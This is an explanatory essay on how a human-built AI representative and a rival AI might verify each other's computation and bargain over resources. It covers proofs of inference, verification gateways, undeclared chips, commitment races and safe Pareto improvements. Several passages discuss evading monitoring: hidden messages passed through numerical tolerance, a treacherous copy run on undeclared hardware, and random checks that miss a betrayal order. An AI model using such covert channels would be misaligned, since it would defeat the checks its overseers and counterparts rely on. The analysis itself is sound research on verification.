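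Some proofs are faster to produce but give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method commits to all the network's intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Its proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. This check is good at catching a company that secretly serves a smaller model, because nearly every value would be wrong. It would be much less likely to catch a designer who had secretly altered a few values off the path.

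### From a proven output to an action

A valid proof does not bind the principals to the output, just as a proof about a delegate does not bind its author. The principals could also run the representative on many slightly different inputs and show the rival only the run whose answer they liked. To prevent this, both sides would have to fix the input and any random numbers the network uses in advance.

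The proof becomes more useful if equipment acts only on it. Suppose the humans promise the rival fuel, and the lock on the fuel store opens for the rival whenever the lock receives a valid proof that the representative approved the transfer. Checking the proof takes so little computing that the lock could be a very simple device, which the two sides could build together and inspect far more easily than a data centre. Like a delegate, such a lock works better for a promise to hand something over than for a promise not to attack.

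These proofs also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Many systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, while those built on hashes are plausibly safe against one. A rival would trust a proof less if it thought the humans' AI might have found a shortcut to solving these problems, which is a more reasonable worry about a possible superintelligence than about ordinary software.

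### Running the network again

A rival that already has the weights may not need a cryptographic proof of an output. It can run the network on the same input, with the same random numbers, and compare the results. This takes about as much computation as the original run, whereas a proof can take a thousand times more. The proof's main advantage is that it can keep the weights secret.

Companies face a version of this problem when they pay for one AI model and suspect that the provider is serving a cheaper one. Some checks compare a compressed fingerprint of the network's internal activity with the values from a second run. In another, several providers run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest. Xia and colleagues note that fingerprints take little computation but give statistical assurance rather than cryptographic certainty.

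Two honest runs can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders. A verifier must either tolerate small differences or force every machine to calculate identically. Cankaya and colleagues warn that whoever runs the model can exploit any tolerance, and a representative could use it to pass hidden messages to the humans or to copies of itself. A rival would be wise to insist on exact reproducibility, even if that slowed the network down.

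### Computers that nobody declared

Neither attestation nor a proof of inference shows what else is running. The humans could run an honest representative on an inspected machine and a treacherous version of it on a hidden one. The closest real problem is how states that distrust each other could verify an agreement to limit AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states would want verification because one that restrained itself could fall behind others that secretly didn't.

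Cankaya and colleagues' design covers the declared data centres. Every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world passes through a gateway, which hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes and demand the data behind them, and a secure facility reruns the computation to see whether it matches. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side watch the parts of the gateway that it doesn't trust. Where details of the traffic could carry a secret message, the gateway replaces them with random numbers that the two sides generate together. The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust.

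The design is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, not to prevent the work itself. It has not yet been built, and it assumes that somebody is watching the site for hidden transmitters. Its random checks have the same weakness as random tests of chips. They would expose a state that misreported 0.1% of its traffic, but 3,200 checks of a million records would have only about a 0.3% chance of including the single message that ordered a betrayal. Even if inspectors found that message, they would find it after it was sent, when the victim might no longer be able to respond. A rival would therefore want the gateway to hold back any command to a weapon until the check was complete.

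That design does not cover undeclared computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses agreements that set a threshold of computing power and verify everything above it, but it considers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for later research. A threshold works well for limiting training, which takes enormous amounts of computing, but is less useful to the rival, because an order to break a treaty could come from a laptop. It would still help the rival rule out a second superintelligence, if running one takes a great many chips.

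One proposal is for the rival to use up the humans' spare computing capacity. If a data centre can do 100 units of work and the representative needs 60, the rival could demand answers to puzzles that take the other 40 units to solve but very little work to check. This fails if the humans have hidden chips or a faster way to solve the puzzles. It would also leave them with no computing power to defend themselves, so it seems plausible only for a short negotiation in which both sides use up their spare capacity.

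Inspectors can search for hidden computers directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It reports that the most demanding standard isn't yet feasible, because that would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware and monitoring for active deception. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines visits with accounts of declared nuclear material, surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. Those samples can reveal a hidden plant through traces of uranium, but a copied program leaves nothing to sample, so inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity use instead.

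*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that mutual verification may fail if states think subversion of chip monitoring is likely enough, even if nobody has subverted it. As a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. A representative can't negotiate while it is switched off, but the humans and the rival could shut down everything else they had declared and leave only the jointly guarded machine running. They would have to do this at the same moment, and each would still have to trust that the other had no undeclared chips running elsewhere.

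## How a readable policy affects the bargain

If the rival has read the representative's policy and confirmed that it is the one running, the two sides can make deals that both can rely on. But the rival can also work out the worst terms the representative would accept. This problem is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one outcome in which both cooperate. A settlement over resources could take many forms, some much better for one side than the other.

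### Dividing 100 units

Suppose the representative and the rival have 100 units to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. By the folk theorem, any split that gives both sides something can be an equilibrium between programs that read each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that each player may then follow the equilibrium it slightly prefers, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

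Designers who feared that bargaining would break down might write a representative that provably accepts any positive offer. A rival that read its code would offer 1 unit and keep 99. Game theorists call the take-it-or-leave-it version of this problem the *ultimatum game*. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict, in the standard analysis the proposer offers as little as possible and the other player accepts. People in experiments typically refuse very unfair offers, even though refusing costs them money.

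A representative that provably refuses anything below 50 does much better. The rival can see that a lower offer would earn it nothing, so it offers 50. Being readable helps here, because a rival that couldn't foresee the refusal might offer 10. But the same reasoning seems to favour refusing anything below 60. If both sides' designers follow it, each program reads the other, finds an incompatible demand and gets nothing.

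The designers might take this risk knowingly. Insisting on 60 earns 60 if the other side gives way and 0 if it doesn't, while settling for 40 earns 40 for certain. Insisting is therefore better on average if the other side gives way more than two-thirds of the time. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how both sides could come to expect this. It describes a program that demands its favourite outcome but yields if the opponent's code makes an unconditional demand. If each side thinks the other is likely enough to submit this program, each does best by submitting an unconditional demand, and the two demands clash. This happens even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because the designers were wrong about each other when they chose the programs.

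### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers two agents that know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first agent will agree only to a deal in which it defects once while the second always cooperates, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second agent would get 1 more by accepting than from mutual defection, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because otherwise every agent that reads its code will offer it only this deal.

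Always refusing unfair terms is wasteful, though, when the other side honestly has a different idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair terms only if they leave both sides worse off than terms you consider fair. He suggests that each side draw up a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair and getting gradually worse for both.

A simple way to apply the rule to a single demand is to randomize whether to accept it. If the representative considers 50 fair and the rival demands 60, the representative accepts with probability just under 5/6. The rival then gets just under 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 60 instead of 50. The same calculation works for larger demands.

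| Rival demands | Representative accepts with probability just under | Representative's average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 75 | 67% | 17 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 |
| 99 | 51% | 0.5 |

In every row, the rival averages just under 50. The representative does worse than under an equal split, but better than if it always refused.

This works only if the representative actually refuses a demand for 60 about one time in six, even though it loses 40 units each time it refuses. A readable policy lets the rival confirm this before deciding what to demand. The refusal also has to be final, since a rival that could keep repeating its demand would eventually get a yes. Yudkowsky similarly argues that selling a buyer fewer paperclips at an unfairly low price does not deter the buyer if it can get the same offer next door.

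### Different ideas of fairness

Now suppose the rival sincerely thinks it deserves 60, perhaps because it starts with more of the resources, and that both sides use the random rule. If the rival proposes its own split, it averages about 50 and the representative about 33. If the representative proposes an equal split, the rival thinks the representative is asking for 10 too many, so it accepts with probability just under 4/5, and both average about 40. Either way, both do worse than they consider fair but much better than with no deal.

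The rival wouldn't gain by pretending to think it deserved 70. If it demanded 70, it would still average just under 50. If the representative proposed an equal split, the rival would have to accept less than 60% of the time to keep up the pretence, and would average 30 instead of 40.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed giving each side the share that the other side considers fair for it. The representative would get 40 and the rival 50, which leaves 10 units unused but is at least as good for both as either of the random outcomes. Another commenter objected that the rival would get 50 whatever share it assigned to the representative, so it could cut the representative's share from 40 to 10, or threaten to, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, by contrast, the rival gets a little less with each further step away from what the representative considers fair.

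None of this determines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that some "magical" definition exists, because there is no common scale for comparing how much two agents want something. *Cooperative Oracles* makes his rule more formal by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The players can then disagree about what is fair, but someone still has to choose the sets.

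If the split depends on what each side wants, a side may also gain by lying about it. In the earlier example of a merged system, each side gets the ten stars that it values at 3 and the other side values at 1. Suppose the system requires each side's stated values to add up to 40, so that neither can claim to want everything more. A rival that had read the humans' values could state 1.01 for each star that humans value at 1, 3.01 for nine of the stars that they value at 3, and 2.81 for the last one. These values add up to 40, and the rival gets the 19 stars for which it stated the higher value. The trick fails if the representative can read the rival's real goals, so a representative that reveals its own goals should insist that the rival do the same.

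### The race to commit

Reading the other side's policy can be a disadvantage. If the rival has irrevocably committed to demanding 99 units, a representative that reads this and then takes the best available option will accept 1. The rival would have much less reason to make that commitment if it expected the representative to commit without reading the rival's policy. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its policy before it learns what the other has done.

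*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent moves second if it has already learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, regardless of clock time. AIs that are good at modelling each other may learn about these commitments very early.

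A simple model shows how costly this can be. Suppose that each side either commits to a demand without looking or waits and reads the other's policy. If both wait, they split the units equally. If only one commits, the other accepts what is left, and if both commit, they get nothing. In one equilibrium the representative commits and the rival waits, and in another they swap roles. If nothing determines who takes which role, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each commits with some probability *c*. When the demand is for 60 units, a side expects:

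- from committing, 60(1 − *c*)
- from waiting, 40*c* + 50(1 − *c*)

These are equal when *c* is 0.2. Both sides then commit 4% of the time, and each averages 48 units. If the demand is for 90, *c* rises to 0.8, both sides commit 64% of the time, and each averages only 18 units.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think about game theory for a little while and then modify themselves to punish bullies, using slightly different standards for what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks even AGIs this capable could make such a mistake, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see it. He also expects threats to be a bigger problem among AGIs than among people, because an AGI can bind itself by altering its own code and others may find the commitment easier to believe. Still, he wasn't certain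 that commitment races would be a serious problem.

Verification doesn't necessarily prevent AIs from committing to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Checking the other's commitment takes time, so both may commit before either learns what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but an AI that visibly backs down invites the other to demand more. Clifton and colleagues agree that neither credible commitments nor full disclosure solves the problem, since agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have done. Techniques that let a representative prove it will keep a promise would also make a rival's threats more credible. Clifton and colleagues warn that making commitments somewhat more credible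 could increase the losses from conflict by emboldening agents to make threats.

Yudkowsky's rule would weaken the motive to race. If the representative treats a demand for 60 the same way whether or not the rival can withdraw it, the rival still averages less than 50 and gains nothing by committing first. But the rival has to know this before it commits. The rule would also reduce the harm from disagreements like the one between Kokotajlo's AGIs, because a small difference over what is fair would lead to an occasional refusal instead of certain war.

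The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests another remedy, in which each side commits to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a specified split. In the model above, with demands for 90, any split that gives both sides more than 18 would be an improvement. According to the agenda, the scheme fails if the two sides specify different splits. The model leaves them a very wide range to choose from.

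### Revealing secrets on condition

A rival that reads the representative's code may learn more than the representative's policy. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that would benefit from revealing some private information if doing so didn't expose them to attack. Its example concerns two countries on the verge of war, but the version here uses the representative and the rival, with numbers added for illustration.

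The rival offers to divide 100 units, and if the representative refuses, they fight. The winner takes all 100 units, but each side loses 10 units by fighting. The representative is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A strong representative can therefore expect 70 units from a war, and a weak one 20. The rival doesn't know whether the representative is strong or weak.

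An offer of 70 satisfies either type and leaves the rival 30. An offer of 20 satisfies only the weak type. It leaves the rival 80 if the representative is weak, but if the representative is strong, they fight and the rival expects 10. The rival does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the representative has less than a 5/7 chance of being strong. If the rival makes that offer, a strong representative has to fight, even though both sides would prefer to avoid the losses from war by giving the representative 80 and the rival 20.

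The representative could avoid the war by proving that it is strong. But the inspection that proved this would also show the rival where the representative is vulnerable to a sneak attack. If the representative would lose more from such an attack than it would gain from the deal, it will refuse the inspection and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each side disclose information on the condition that the other makes certain commitments. The representative reveals its strength and its weak point only if the rival's program commits the rival to the agreed split and to not attacking. If the rival submits any other program, the representative reveals nothing and punishes the rival.

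"Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure" proves a folk theorem for any number of players with private information. The possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly the feasible ones in which each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without disclosing theirs. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but couldn't verifiably disclose information, so equilibrium also required that nobody gain by lying about their private information. That requirement rules out some efficient agreements. It isn't needed here because players can check the information others disclose.

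The theorem's assumptions are strong. Players can stay silent but can't fake a disclosure. They start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets, have a random signal that they all trust, and can commit to programs that respond to each other's programs. The theorem also allows many equilibria, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that choosing among them could itself lead to conflict.

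They also give a version that doesn't require identical programs, based on the simulating program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running the simulation. Here, cooperating means revealing the private information and playing the agreed part. A player that switches to another program gains at most *u*[1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. This limit is about 2% of *u* if ε is 0.01 and about 23% if ε is 0.1.

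Handing over source code could reveal an agent's private information before any condition on sharing it applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information separate from the code for the agent's strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could meet in a sealed environment that would erase itself if a copy tried to send out anything it shouldn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

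### Making a failed bargain less costly

Two sides that might not reach an agreement can still try to limit the damage if they don't. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how they bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two sides that would have gone to war over a territory could agree to hold a lottery instead, with each side as likely to get the territory as it would have been in the war. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for cases where people send delegates to bargain for them.

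DiGiovanni and colleagues adapt it to program games. Suppose that incompatible demands in the 100-unit game lead to a war that leaves each side with −50. A *renegotiation program* first works out what the two sides' original programs would do. If the result would be war, it proposes an outcome that is better for both sides. If the other side's renegotiation program proposes the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they go to war. Neither side has to lower its original demand.

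But both sides still have to propose the same improvement. The representative might propose an equal split and the rival a 60–40 split in its own favour, so the original dispute reappears. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and that set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a shared outcome that can't be improved for both sides.

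They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both at least a minimum payoff. An outcome is efficient if no other makes one side better off without hurting the other, and a side's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the 100-unit game, that is 0, which a side gets if it concedes everything, so the two sides would avoid the war but might divide none of the units. The minimum is worth more in the paper's main example, where two AI assistants are arranging a meeting and each prefers a different time. A third time is as good for each side as giving way to the other. If both insist on their favourite, they meet at the third time instead of not meeting.

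The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's. A side can safely accept a fallback that gives the other no more than it would have got by conceding, because the other then has no reason to hold out for it. The proof assumes that each side is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding this fallback. Each program must also be able to recognise from the other's code whether the other renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't guarantee more than the minimum in general, since players with certain beliefs get only that much even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

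Replacing war with renegotiation is a safe improvement only if the original demands stay the same. When a clash leads to war, insisting on 60 is better than settling for 40 only if the other side gives way more than 82% of the time. If renegotiation replaces war with an outcome worth 0 to each side, that figure drops to 67%. If each side is 75% sure the other will give way, both would settle for 40 without renegotiation, but with it both would insist on 60 and end up with 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It regards the exact condition as an open question.

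*Surrogate goals* are another kind of safe Pareto improvement, meant to make threats less harmful. The representative would treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it treats a threat to hurt humans. If the harmless threat took slightly fewer resources to make, the rival would switch to it, and nobody would be hurt if the rival carried it out. The rival would have to verify that the representative was just as likely to give in to the harmless threat, which comes close to verifying a value. A surrogate goal may work only if the representative adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war that leaves no humans to approve the change.

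In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that don't require knowing how anyone makes decisions. In one example, two countries dispute a seaway. Each writes down whether it would send its navy or make a diplomatic claim, and they reveal their choices together. They have agreed in advance what they will do for each pair of choices, using lotteries where necessary, so that each result is at least as good for both as the real contest would have been. If one country backs down, for instance, it gets 2 instead of 0, and the winner still gets 5. This assumes that the countries choose on paper as they would have in the real dispute.

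Anyone can check afterwards whether the countries did what they agreed, without knowing how they reached their decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect courts or the threat of a bad reputation to enforce such agreements. Neither would deter a betrayal that destroyed the victim, so the representative and the rival would still need to bind each other in advance.
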